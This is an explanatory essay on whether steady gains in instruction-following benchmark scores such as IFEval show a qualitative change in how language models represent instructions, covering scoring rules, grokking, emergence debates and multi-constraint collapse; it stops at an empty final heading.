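# Whether smooth benchmark gains can show a qualitative shift in how language models understand instructions

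## Instruction-following benchmarks and how their scores are read

An instruction-following benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with explicit demands on the answer, such as a word limit or a required format. Researchers use it to measure how well a language model does what a user asks. They usually average the model's results across the prompts into a single aggregate score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and the scores tend to rise over successive releases.

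Suppose three generations of a developer's models score 60, 68 and 76 on an instruction-following benchmark, and we want to know whether the latest model understands instructions differently from the first. The steady increase has several possible explanations. Each model may handle more requests of the kinds in its training data, or act more reliably on information it already represented, or the models may at some point have begun to encode instructions in a new way. To choose among these explanations, we need some terms for how developers build these models and a close look at what one point on the benchmark consists of.

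### How a model comes to follow instructions

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may respond to a request by answering it or by writing more requests. Developers then apply instruction tuning. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) describes this as updating the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, on large collections of instructions paired with responses. Preference training usually follows and pushes the model towards answers that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate more highly. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Post-training means all training after pretraining, including instruction tuning.

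Loss is the number that training pushes down. For instruction tuning Han and Huang write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where x_i is a prompt, y_i the reference answer to it, n the number of pairs, and p the probability that the model gives to that answer. The more probable the reference answers, the lower the loss. At a single token, a model that gives the right continuation a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69; at 0.8 the loss falls to 0.22. Han and Huang take a lower loss to indicate stronger instruction following. As a working assumption for selecting training data this is reasonable, but loss and benchmark score are different quantities. The loss compares the model with one reference answer, whereas a benchmark accepts any answer that meets the demands.

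Scale means the size of a training effort, measured by the number of parameters, the amount of text and the computing power used. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training, so researchers can use checkpoints to test the same model early and late.

Benchmark scores can rise substantially without a larger model. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, on IFEval, the most popular benchmark of this kind. The model scored 72.8 after instruction tuning, 81.1 after preference training and 82.4 in its final version. The researchers also trained the 81.1 checkpoint with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for following checkable instructions, including the kinds in IFEval, and its score rose to 92.2. The model's size and pretraining were the same throughout,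 so a reader who sees scores of 60, 68 and 76 across successive generations should first find out whether size, pretraining or later training changed between them.

Rewards of this sort are fairly new. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes early work that relied on example answers or human feedback, and more recent work that reuses the benchmarks' own checking programs as the reward. The same code can now be used both to train a model and to test it.

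Everything so far concerns a model's inputs and outputs. Between them, each layer of the network computes long lists of numbers called hidden activations, and a claim about how a model represents an instruction is a claim about these numbers. Researchers examine them mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations, such as whether the prompt asked for capital letters. If the probe works on prompts outside its training set, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it. Researchers use interventions to test whether it does. They change the activations, for instance by replacing those from a capital-letters prompt with those from an ordinary prompt, and check whether the output changes.

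### The Turking Test

In 2020 much of the excitement about language models was about few-shot prompting, in which researchers give a model several worked examples of a task and then a new case. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) pointed out that people also learn tasks from descriptions. "Write the fourth word of the following sentence" is much shorter than a dozen sentences paired with their fourth words. An instruction can also explicitly rule things out, which examples do only by implication.

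The Turking Test is named after "turkers", the people who do small paid jobs on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Efrat and Levy adapted the guidelines that turkers had followed to write items for three well-known language datasets, and gave them to GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They also added simpler tasks, such as listing the nouns in a sentence or writing its nth word.

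The marking was generous. Human annotators ignored introductory remarks and accepted any answer that began with a valid response, whatever followed. Efrat and Levy also refined the wording of the instructions to suit the model and reported results from whichever text-generation method did best. GPT-2 still did poorly. On the first dataset, which asked for one true, one possibly true and one false statement about a photo caption, 0.4% of its outputs followed the instructions. The figure was 0.2% for writing questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and 4.2% for writing questions about news highlights. The news guidelines forbade "why" questions and some "how" questions, but 49% of the outputs contained at least one such question. When asked to write the nth word, GPT-2 was correct 2% of the time.

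GPT-2 had only been pretrained, and many of its errors were consistent with that. In 24% of the news outputs it added to the list of highlights, and in 19% of the caption outputs it continued writing the instructions. It scored so low under such lenient rules that, by any definition of instruction understanding, it showed almost none on these tasks. Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret, and the details of the marking matter more for them.

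### How IFEval works

Human marking is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and marking by another language model inherits that model's biases. Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google therefore limited IFEval, the benchmark they introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), to constraints that a short, deterministic program can check. They chose 25 types of constraint in nine groups: length (such as a minimum number of words or an exact number of paragraphs), keywords, the language of the reply, capitalisation, punctuation, required content (such as a postscript), format (such as JSON), opening and closing phrases, and combinations (such as two separate responses to one request).

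The benchmark has 541 prompts. Zhou and colleagues wrote them by appending one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base request. They used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations and to rephrase the remaining prompts, then checked and edited every prompt by hand. They varied the phrasing because a single fixed wording would make it hard to tell whether a model follows a constraint or has only learned to respond to that wording.

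One of the prompts is about whether Prada or Nike is the better brand for sneakers. The answer must meet three constraints, each with its own check: it must be in English and entirely in capital letters, include a postscript that starts with "P.S.", and use the word "sneaker" at least ten times.

A prompt might ask for a reply in all capitals that uses "sneaker" ten times and ends with a postscript. Suppose the model begins with "Sure, here is my answer:" on its own line, continues in capitals, uses "sneaker" eight times and ends with a proper postscript. Strict scoring checks the reply as it stands, so only the postscript passes. The opening line breaks the capitals constraint, and "sneaker" appears too few times. Loose scoring checks eight versions of the reply: the original, and every combination of removing the first line, removing the last line and stripping the asterisks that mark bold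 or italic text. A constraint passes if any version satisfies it. Without its first line the reply is all in capitals, so two of the three constraints now pass, but the word count still fails.

Zhou and colleagues introduced loose scoring because the strict check wrongly fails some good answers, such as one that puts a required closing phrase in bold. They acknowledge that loose scoring can also wrongly pass a reply that breaks a word limit, because the program has cut a line from it, so they treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

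Results are then averaged by prompt or by instruction. Prompt-level accuracy is the percentage of prompts for which the reply meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the percentage of individual constraints met across the whole benchmark, where an "instruction" is one constraint and the 541 prompts contain 834 of them. Under loose scoring, the imagined sneaker reply meets two of its three constraints, so it adds two passes to the instruction-level count but none to the prompt-level count. The gap is easy to see on a full run in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), which includes a test of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model after some further fine-tuning.

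*On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* reports two strict scores for the same set of replies. The replies satisfied every constraint in 380 of 541 prompts (70.24%) and 647 of 834 individual constraints (77.58%).

Combining two levels with two degrees of strictness gives four scores. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on a training method for complex instructions, reports all four for DeepSeek-v3.2, a large Chinese model. These can be compared with the first results Zhou and colleagues published.

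| Model | Prompt, strict | Prompt, loose | Instruction, strict | Instruction, loose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 S (August 2023) | 43.07 | 46.95 | 55.76 | 59.11 | Zhou and colleagues |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 76.89 | 79.30 | 83.57 | 85.37 | Zhou and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 86.4 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 93.5 | *STAIF* |

For DeepSeek-v3.2, the choice of rule changes the score by 7.1 points, nearly as much as the gain between generations in the imagined series of 60, 68 and 76. *STAIF* also summarises models by the mean of the four, a fifth way of reporting. A developer who changed rules between releases could produce most of an eight-point gain without changing the model. Comparison is safer when one outside evaluator runs every model under one rule, as in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025), which uses strict accuracy on all 541 prompts.

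If 60, 68 and 76 are prompt-level scores on IFEval under the same scoring rule, the three models pass about 325, 368 and 411 prompts, a net gain of about 43 each time. Treating the prompts as a random sample of similar requests gives each score a standard error of roughly two points, so chance alone is a poor explanation for gains of eight points. The improvement is therefore real in the sense that the later models meet more of the prompts' demands.

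A model can score higher on IFEval without giving better answers. No check in the sneaker item concerns Prada or Nike, so a paragraph about the weather would earn full marks if it were written in English capitals, used "sneaker" ten times and ended with a postscript. Goldstein and colleagues criticize IFEval in general for leaving the main task out of the score.

### How close current models are to the ceiling

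GPT-4's strict prompt-level score of 76.89 in November 2023 left plenty of room for improvement, but little remains. LLM Reference's *IFEval* page ranks 151 models and relies heavily on developers' own figures. As of 1 December 2026, its top three scores were 96.8, 96.7 and 96.5. The third is the easiest to interpret because the developer, Sarvam.ai, specified strict prompt-level accuracy averaged over four samples. The top entry has no recorded evaluator, and some lower entries are loose scores, so the exact order is not very reliable.

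A model that scores 96.5% fails about 19 of the 541 prompts, and a rise to 96.8% is a difference of less than two prompts. Some of the remaining failures may be checker errors, since Zhou and colleagues say that programs can fully verify very few instructions.

Near the ceiling, larger models also no longer reliably score higher. LFM3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, ranks second, based on a score reported by its developer, Liquid AI. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, Qwen's model cards list 89.8 for the version with 4 billion parameters, 91.5 for the one with 9 billion and 95.0 for the one with 27 billion. The version with 397 billion scores 92.6 in a table from Alibaba Cloud, which also lists GPT-5.2 at 94.8 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 90.9. LFM3-1.7B scores higher than GPT-5.2, but few people would conclude that it understands instructions better.

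Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the high scores to overfitting. They argue that most models have become good at IFEval's 25 constraint types in particular. Their benchmark, IFBench, uses unfamiliar constraint types, and other researchers test cousin prompts, which change a familiar request slightly. Whatever the cause, IFEval can measure very little further change in the top-ranked models. A series of scores like 60, 68, 76 now has to come from older models, checkpoints partway through training, or a harder benchmark.

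## Three explanations of a rising score

Suppose an early model answers in capital letters about half the time when prompted to, and its successor does so almost every time. Any of three explanations would account for the higher score on the same prompts. The successor may have trained on more phrasings of the request. The early model may have registered the request every time but often reverted to lowercase after a sentence or two. Or the successor may have replaced separate learned responses to "in capitals", "uppercase only" and "no lowercase letters" with a single encoding of which letters the answer may contain.

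If wider coverage explains the rising score, the model is handling more cases that resemble its training data. This explanation needs a boundary on what counts as resembling, or any success could count. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines such a boundary for small artificial tasks. It treats two fragments of input as interchangeable if the training data contain both in identical surroundings at least k times, with the same output for both each time. An input is within coverage if a chain of such swaps connects it to an input in the training data. For example, if "in capitals" and "in uppercase" have led to the same answers in several otherwise identical prompts, coverage includes a new "in uppercase" prompt when the training data contain the same prompt with "in capitals". The definition applies to inputs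 of fixed length with one-token answers, so for real prompts it illustrates the idea but isn't something to calculate. If wider coverage fully explains the rise, the later model does no better than the earlier one on inputs outside the boundary.

Better use means that the score rises because the model acts more reliably on instruction information it already represented. For this to be true, the earlier model's activations must have contained that information in a form that could have produced the right output. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a clear instance in small image generators. They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. For part of the training, the models failed when prompted but drew small blue circles when the researchers intervened on their activations. The prompt alone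 didn't work until much later. Park and colleagues suspect that language models have hidden abilities too, and cite benchmark tasks where prompts that encouraged step-by-step reasoning greatly improved results. That evidence is weaker, because writing out the steps also gives a model more computation to work with.

Changed representation means that the score rises because the model encodes instructions in a new way that works for both familiar and unfamiliar cases. Encoding an instruction takes more than computing something on the way to an answer. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables behaviour that withstands small changes in circumstances, and the state plays a causal part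 in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. A driver finding a route uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents only the streets. A probe that finds "capitals" in a model's activations establishes only the first condition.

A single rise of 16 points can contain a share of each.

### Two models with identical totals

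Imagine a benchmark of 500 prompts, of which 400 are of familiar kinds and 100 are unfamiliar. Two models improve on it as follows.

| | Familiar items (80%) | Unfamiliar items (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, before | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| Model A, after | 90 | 20 | 76 |
| Model B, before | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| Model B, after | 75 | 80 | 76 |

Model A passes 80 more familiar prompts and no more unfamiliar ones. Model B passes 20 more familiar prompts and 60 more unfamiliar ones. Both gain 80 prompts, so their aggregate scores are identical before and after. With F for the familiar score and U for the unfamiliar one, the total is

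$$S = 0.8F + 0.2U$$

and S = 76 fits everything from F = 95, U = 0 to F = 70, U = 100. A reader who knows only the total cannot tell whether the model fails every unfamiliar prompt or passes them all.

Publishing the two subscores would help a lot. B's 60-point gain on unfamiliar items is strong evidence that wider coverage isn't the whole explanation, provided those items were still unfamiliar to the later version. If the developer added similar prompts to the training data between versions, wider coverage may explain the gain.

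Even with clean data, the subscores do not show whether a model changed how it represents instructions or got better at using what it already represented. The earlier version of B may have encoded the unfamiliar constraints well but seldom acted on them. A's result is also ambiguous, because a model can improve on familiar prompts by learning more cases or by acting more consistently on what it already encodes. But A's score on the unfamiliar items stayed at 20, which is evidence against a new encoding that works for both familiar and unfamiliar items.

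### Sudden, qualitative and internal changes

A change in a model can be sudden or gradual. It is qualitative if the model now works by a different method, and quantitative if the model does more with the old one. It can be behavioural, occurring in the outputs, or internal, occurring in the activations and weights. Experiments on small networks have shown that these three distinctions are independent, so a qualitative shift inside a model need not be sudden or produce a jump in the score.

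A general rule can form gradually. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny relative of current language models, to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113 as hours do at 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did poorly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

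Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method from the weights. The network turns each number into rotations around a circle, using five frequencies, then combines the rotations and reads off the sum. Removing those five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it. When the researchers measured performance throughout training with only the five frequencies left in, it improved steadily well before test accuracy jumped, so the network had changed its method gradually. The jump came during a later phase, in which training removed the memorised answers.

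A model can learn a narrow trick suddenly. In one of Chang and colleagues' tasks, the input is three tokens from a set of 50. A random table maps the first two tokens to an intermediate value, and a second random table maps that value and the third token to the answer. Because the tables are random, there is no arithmetic to discover, and a model can handle new combinations only by learning which fragments are interchangeable. As the number of training examples, rather than the training time, increased, models of the GPT-2 design went from failure on new combinations to complete success at around 20,000 examples. Even after this jump, the models are still pattern matching, and the method fails on combinations that can't be reached by swapping interchangeable fragments in the training examples. In a run with 10,000 examples, accuracy on those combinations stayed at about 1 in 50, which is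 chance, however long training continued.

A model can also perform well without a tidy internal organisation. Chang and colleagues made a harder version of the task in which the second token affects the answer twice, once through the intermediate value and once directly. After extremely long training on most of the possible combinations, a model reached 96% accuracy on new ones. It still encoded the intermediate value separately for each value of the second token, rather than using one shared encoding. The circle-drawing models, by contrast, changed internally some time before ordinary prompting revealed it.

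Researchers chose these toy systems because the correct method is known in advance. The systems show that each combination is possible, but not how often each occurs when a large model learns to follow instructions.

### What Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell require

Emergent abilities in language models are usually defined by behaviour. Smaller models lack the ability, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, consider this a poor use of a word that already has a stricter meaning in other sciences. There, emergence means that a system has become organised so that it can be predicted from a shorter description. For example, predicting a fluid from its molecules requires the position and momentum of each one, but fluid dynamics uses only a few bulk quantities, such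 as pressure and total mass. Replacing fine detail with a few summary variables is called coarse-graining, and it need not happen abruptly.

For a language model, Krakauer and colleagues require successful performance together with new coarse-grained representations inside the network that account for it. They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

- scaling produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description;
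- a rapid transition, like a phase transition in physics, produces one;
- the system exploits compressed internal representations;
- it finds a new "alphabet" of components for encoding regularities;
- abilities from one task carry over to others.

A jump in performance is not enough to show emergence. A computer program that works only once its final loop is in place also jumps from failure to success, and Krakauer and colleagues do not count that as emergence.

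They are especially cautious about language models because of how these models acquire their abilities. The molecules in a gas are identical and follow simple rules, whereas training adjusts each of a model's parameters individually on an enormous body of human text. Training may therefore have programmed an ability in piece by piece. In the extreme case, a model would have an internal counterpart for every regularity in the data and no summary of any of them. For instruction following, this would be the most extreme form of wider coverage.

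One of the more promising candidates that Krakauer and colleagues consider is Othello-GPT, a transformer that trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello, yet encodes the state of the board. They still hesitate, noting a later claim that this internal board is a large "bag of heuristics" and finding only weak evidence that the model relies on that board. Yetman is more confident. He points out that when researchers withheld a quarter of the game tree from training, the model still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games. A large collection of local rules that each apply to many positions could explain this result more easily than memorised sequences could, so his reading and the "bag of heuristics" claim are closer than they first appear.

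Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that these abilities are genuinely emergent because they arise from huge numbers of simple units working together and can't be derived from any one unit. He thinks people arguing about metrics overlook this. He may be right, but by this definition almost anything a network learns is emergent, including the gains of both model A and model B. The stricter criterion is more useful for deciding whether a model has changed how it represents instructions.

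To count as changed representation, a new encoding must meet the criterion of Krakauer and colleagues and also work on unfamiliar cases. In Chang and colleagues' simpler task, the models gathered interchangeable fragments into tight clusters of activations, and causal tests confirmed that the clusters helped to produce the answers. This organisation arguably meets the criterion because it is new, compressed and has a causal role, but it did not help the models outside coverage.

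### Lookup tables and partial rules

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length. It would converse like a person, but only by retrieving stored replies. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) puts the table at 10^400 entries for conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, uses physical considerations such as the age of the universe to limit how long a conversation any such machine could sustain. A model with eight billion parameters, at 16 bits each, holds about 1.3 × 10^11 bits, so it cannot be storing a reply to everything a user might type.

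But a benchmark is much smaller than the space of possible conversations. A table of 541 stored answers, one for each prompt, could score 100% on IFEval. By the definitions above, filling in that table only widens coverage, because each answer adds one pass and doesn't help with any other prompt.

Limited memory also doesn't rule out tables with broader entries. IFEval combines one to three constraints from 25 types, which allows at most 2,625 combinations if no type repeats, and a model could easily hold a routine for each. Yetman describes a related device, the fuzzy hash table, which files inputs by shared features. An English-French translator of this sort might file the unknown word "kitty" with "kitten" because they share letter pairs, and correctly output "chaton". He argues that the files are themselves representations of input features. That seems right, so asking whether a model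 uses a table or representations is too crude. A model with 25 routines, one for each constraint type, does represent those types, but it may be unable to follow a twenty-sixth.

Partial rules are harder to classify. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 may have been following addition, or may have been following "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All their past answers fit both rules. In Barman and colleagues' experiments, models added almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. A model that had the full rule but ran short of memory or precision should get worse gradually, so the researchers interpret the sudden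 drop as a failure to learn the rule. They also examined six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range of lengths that models could handle, some considerably, but accuracy still dropped suddenly beyond that range.

Still, a model that correctly adds unseen five-digit numbers has learned more than a list of answers, even if it fails at twelve digits. Every claim of changed representation should therefore specify the domain it covers. Suppose a model acquires an encoding of word limits that works for unseen limits between 50 and 500 but fails above that. Its representation has changed for that range, but not for length in general. Yetman's example of a map of Toronto shows why such gaps go unnoticed. The map is right about the highways and wrong about everything else, yet it serves a driver perfectly well if she never leaves the highways. A benchmark may likewise test only the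 cases that a model represents correctly. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) allows for pockets of memorisation alongside real understanding in a single system, which seems a likelier description of an instruction-following model than either extreme.

### The objection from abstract patterns

The distinction between wider coverage and changed representation disappears if either term is defined too broadly. Any behaviour fits some pattern if the description is abstract enough. One could say that Model B has matched the pattern "the prompt states a constraint and the answer satisfies it", and that its 60 new passes on unfamiliar prompts are further instances of that pattern, so B has simply covered more cases. No result could count against this description. It resembles what Yetman calls the most unified account of all phenomena, "what happens, happens", which is true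 but explains nothing. The term "representation" can be used just as loosely. Yetman cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that machine-learning researchers call practically any step between input and output a representation. On that usage, every improvement involves a changed representation.

Limits on memory help distinguish the explanations. A pattern explains B's behaviour only if B can apply it using a fixed number of parameters. If B relies on separately stored cases, the store has to grow with the number of constraints B can follow. If a compact encoding handles many constraints, including new ones, then "matching an abstract pattern" is another name for changed representation. Training can also favour the compact encoding well before memory runs out. Nanda and colleagues attribute the removal of memorised answers to weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, and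 found no grokking without regularisation of this sort. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports an explanation in which memorising and general circuits compete and differ in efficiency under that penalty.

The other safeguard is to predict results on new cases. Anyone who attributes a rising score to wider coverage should specify, before the test, which prompts the training data cover. Chang and colleagues can do this with an algorithm for their tasks, and the expected accuracy on all other prompts is chance. If a model then succeeds on prompts outside the specified set, a defender of wider coverage can enlarge the set, but only by abandoning the original prediction. Experiments with invented languages are one attempt to find prompts that are clearly outside it.

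Neither safeguard rules out quus. Its definition is barely longer than that of addition, so limited memory doesn't exclude it, and any finite set of tests is compatible with some rule that goes wrong just beyond them. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on held-out items, even under a deliberate shift away from the training data, is insufficient evidence of a general rule. They are right that it isn't proof, but a researcher comparing explanations needs less than proof. One correct answer to an addition problem with a number above 57 refutes the original quus, and success on tests further from the training data leaves only rival rules that fail at more remote and more arbitrary points. Nanda and colleagues studied a finite problem, where they could read the method from the weights and also check all 12,769 pairs. Instructions have no such complete list, so a claim that a model represents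 them in a new way must include the range over which researchers have tested it.

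## How the choice of metric creates or hides a jump

The shape of a score curve depends on the scoring rule as well as on the models, and a strict rule can make steady improvement look like a jump. This matters because much of the case for qualitative shifts in language models rests on curves that stay flat and then rise steeply. In these curves, small models fail a test completely and a large one passes most of it, which suggests that the large one does something new.

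### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the behavioural definition of emergent abilities as abilities that appear only in larger models. On its graphs of score against training computation, scores for an emergent ability typically stay near random guessing up to some scale, then clearly rise.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected dozens of examples from earlier work of abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA family, scores rose at 68 billion. On MMLU, a collection of 57 tests in subjects such as history and law, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing. GPT-3 failed a test of word meaning called Word in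 Context even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that a different architecture might be necessary. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion without that change.

Instruction following is also on the list. In one early experiment, instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks and helped only at 68 billion. Such a threshold could indicate a new way of handling instructions, but this one reflected a particular training recipe. Other researchers soon induced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, and OpenAI's InstructGPT, at 1.3 billion, beat much larger models in human ratings. Wei and colleagues report both results and accept that scale is only one of the factors.

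### From token accuracy to exact match

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposes that many of these jumps come from how outputs are scored. The paper uses "emergent" for changes in a model's outputs that are both sharp and unpredictable as scale increases, and it tries to show how smooth improvement could produce them.

Their argument begins with the loss. As the models in a family grow, their average loss per token falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law as an illustration, though any smooth decline would do. A loss of $\mathcal{L}$ corresponds to a probability $p = e^{-\mathcal{L}}$ of producing the right token, so this probability rises smoothly as well. Now suppose that the test gives credit only if all m tokens of the answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of full credit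 is

$$p^m = e^{-m\mathcal{L}}$$

For an answer of ten tokens, three models might compare as follows.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from the first model to the second removes four errors per answer and adds 35 points of exact match, while going from the second to the third removes less than one error and adds 56 points. Near p = 0.5, one more percentage point of token accuracy adds about 0.02 points of exact match, compared with about 4 near p = 0.9. Exact match barely rises until the answers are nearly right and then rises steeply, even though nothing special happens to the model between these points.

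Small tests exaggerate the effect. On 100 questions, the first model in the table would get an average of 0.1 right, so nine times out of ten it would score zero and seem to lack the ability. Testing too few models has a similar result. Schaeffer and colleagues could query four sizes of GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. A steady climb between the last two would look like a jump because there is no model in between.

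Token errors are not independent. In an addition problem, for example, a missed carry in one column makes the next digit wrong. Because errors cluster, the curve under all-or-nothing scoring is less steep than a formula that assumes independence predicts, but full credit still gets harder as answers get longer.

Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, because the answer is a single choice. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact match could disguise gradual improvement, but cited classification tasks as evidence that this was at most a partial explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is discontinuous. With two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.49 scores 0, and a model that gives it 0.51 scores 1. If the probabilities on many questions cross 0.5 at about the same model scale, the total score jumps.

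### Testing the metric explanation

In the cleanest test, Schaeffer and colleagues showed each GPT-3 model two worked examples, then asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed near zero in the smaller models and rose sharply in the largest. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an answer into the correct one. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as expected from the formula.

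This is strong evidence about arithmetic in GPT-3, since only the scoring changed. For other model families, the paper had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 tasks. An automatic measure of emergence flagged possible cases under at most 5 of the suite's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of cases that Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grade. That percentage depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, so it is hard to interpret. LaMDA provides more telling evidence, because its jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

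Schaeffer and colleagues also raise the problem of multiple comparisons. BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 model families. That makes nearly 90,000 combinations, rather than the million given in their paper, but still enough for some curves to jump by chance.

Finally, they created jumps on purpose in small image models, where nobody had reported any. One type of network compresses and reconstructs photographs, and its error shrinks smoothly as the network grows. When the researchers counted a reconstruction as successful only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, an ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They did the same with handwritten digits by giving credit only if a network classified every digit in a group correctly.

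In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper concludes more cautiously that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly allows that language models may have real ones.

### Several constraints in one prompt

Prompts often contain several instructions. Under a strict score, a response passes only if it follows all of them, just as it passes exact match only if every token is correct. If a model follows each of k instructions with probability s, independently of the others, it follows all k with probability $s^k$.

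| Constraints in the prompt | Each met 80% of the time | Each met 90% | Each met 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 64% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 41% | 66% | 81% |
| 8 | 17% | 43% | 66% |

Suppose a new release raises the rate at which a model satisfies single constraints from 80% to 95%. On a benchmark with one constraint per prompt, the score would rise by 15 points. On a benchmark where the model must satisfy all eight constraints in a prompt, the score would rise from 17% to 66%, and the developer might well describe this as a breakthrough. Wider coverage, better use or a changed representation could each have caused the underlying 15-point gain.

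IFEval is fairly safe from this distortion because its prompts contain only about 1.5 constraints on average. If GPT-4's success on each constraint were independent of the others, its strict score on individual constraints would imply a prompt-level score of roughly 76%, close to the published 76.89%.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types. A typical prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program checks each constraint. With one constraint, the models succeeded 70.7% of the time. With eight, they met 41% of the individual constraints but satisfied all eight only 5.7% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, dropped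 below 50% success on whole prompts at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

Multiplying the success rates of independent constraints is enough to explain this collapse, although Vasileva calls it a phase transition, which suggests something more. The formula she fitted to success on whole prompts is approximately $e^{-0.376k}$, or about $0.69^k$. This is almost exactly the curve for $k$ independent constraints that are each met 69% of the time, which is close to the models' success rate on single constraints. At eight constraints, a constant rate of 70.7% would give 6.2%, compared with the 5.7% she observed.

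The match is partly luck, because two departures from the simple model cancel out. First, the success rate for each constraint falls by about 8% of its value with every constraint added, from about 72% to 41%. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives only 0.08%, far below 5.7%. Second, 41% is an average over very different models. If half the models met each constraint 80% of the time and the other half 2%, the average would also be 41%, but the strong half alone would bring success on whole prompts to 8.4%.

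Vasileva's own comparison uses the pass rates of the particular constraints in each prompt. Actual success is also higher here than it would be if the constraints were independent, by 26 points with one constraint and about 1 point with twelve. The 26-point gap cannot come from constraints helping each other, since there is only one. Her baseline probably uses pass rates averaged over prompts of every length, which are lower than the rates for constraints on their own. She also measured the correlation between failures on pairs of constraints. It averaged only 0.067, and the strongest correlations involved constraints that depend on the same feature of the answer. For instance, a reply with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint on sentence count.

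Vasileva concludes that the collapse comes from multiplying many numbers below one and needs no interference between constraints. In any case, the drop cannot show a change in how a model represents instructions, because each model has the same weights at one constraint as at twelve and only the prompt changes.

Multiplication doesn't explain the declining success rate for individual constraints. The decline is much steeper for some constraints than for others. On prompts with eight or more constraints, models kept 89% of their original success at avoiding a forbidden word. With each added constraint, success on structural constraints fell by twice as large a share of its baseline as success on word constraints. Part of the decline may come from the test conditions. Raising the output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved Claude 4.7 Opus from tenth place to second, and a larger budget also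 slowed DeepSeek V4 Pro's decline considerably.

### Thresholds under continuous metrics

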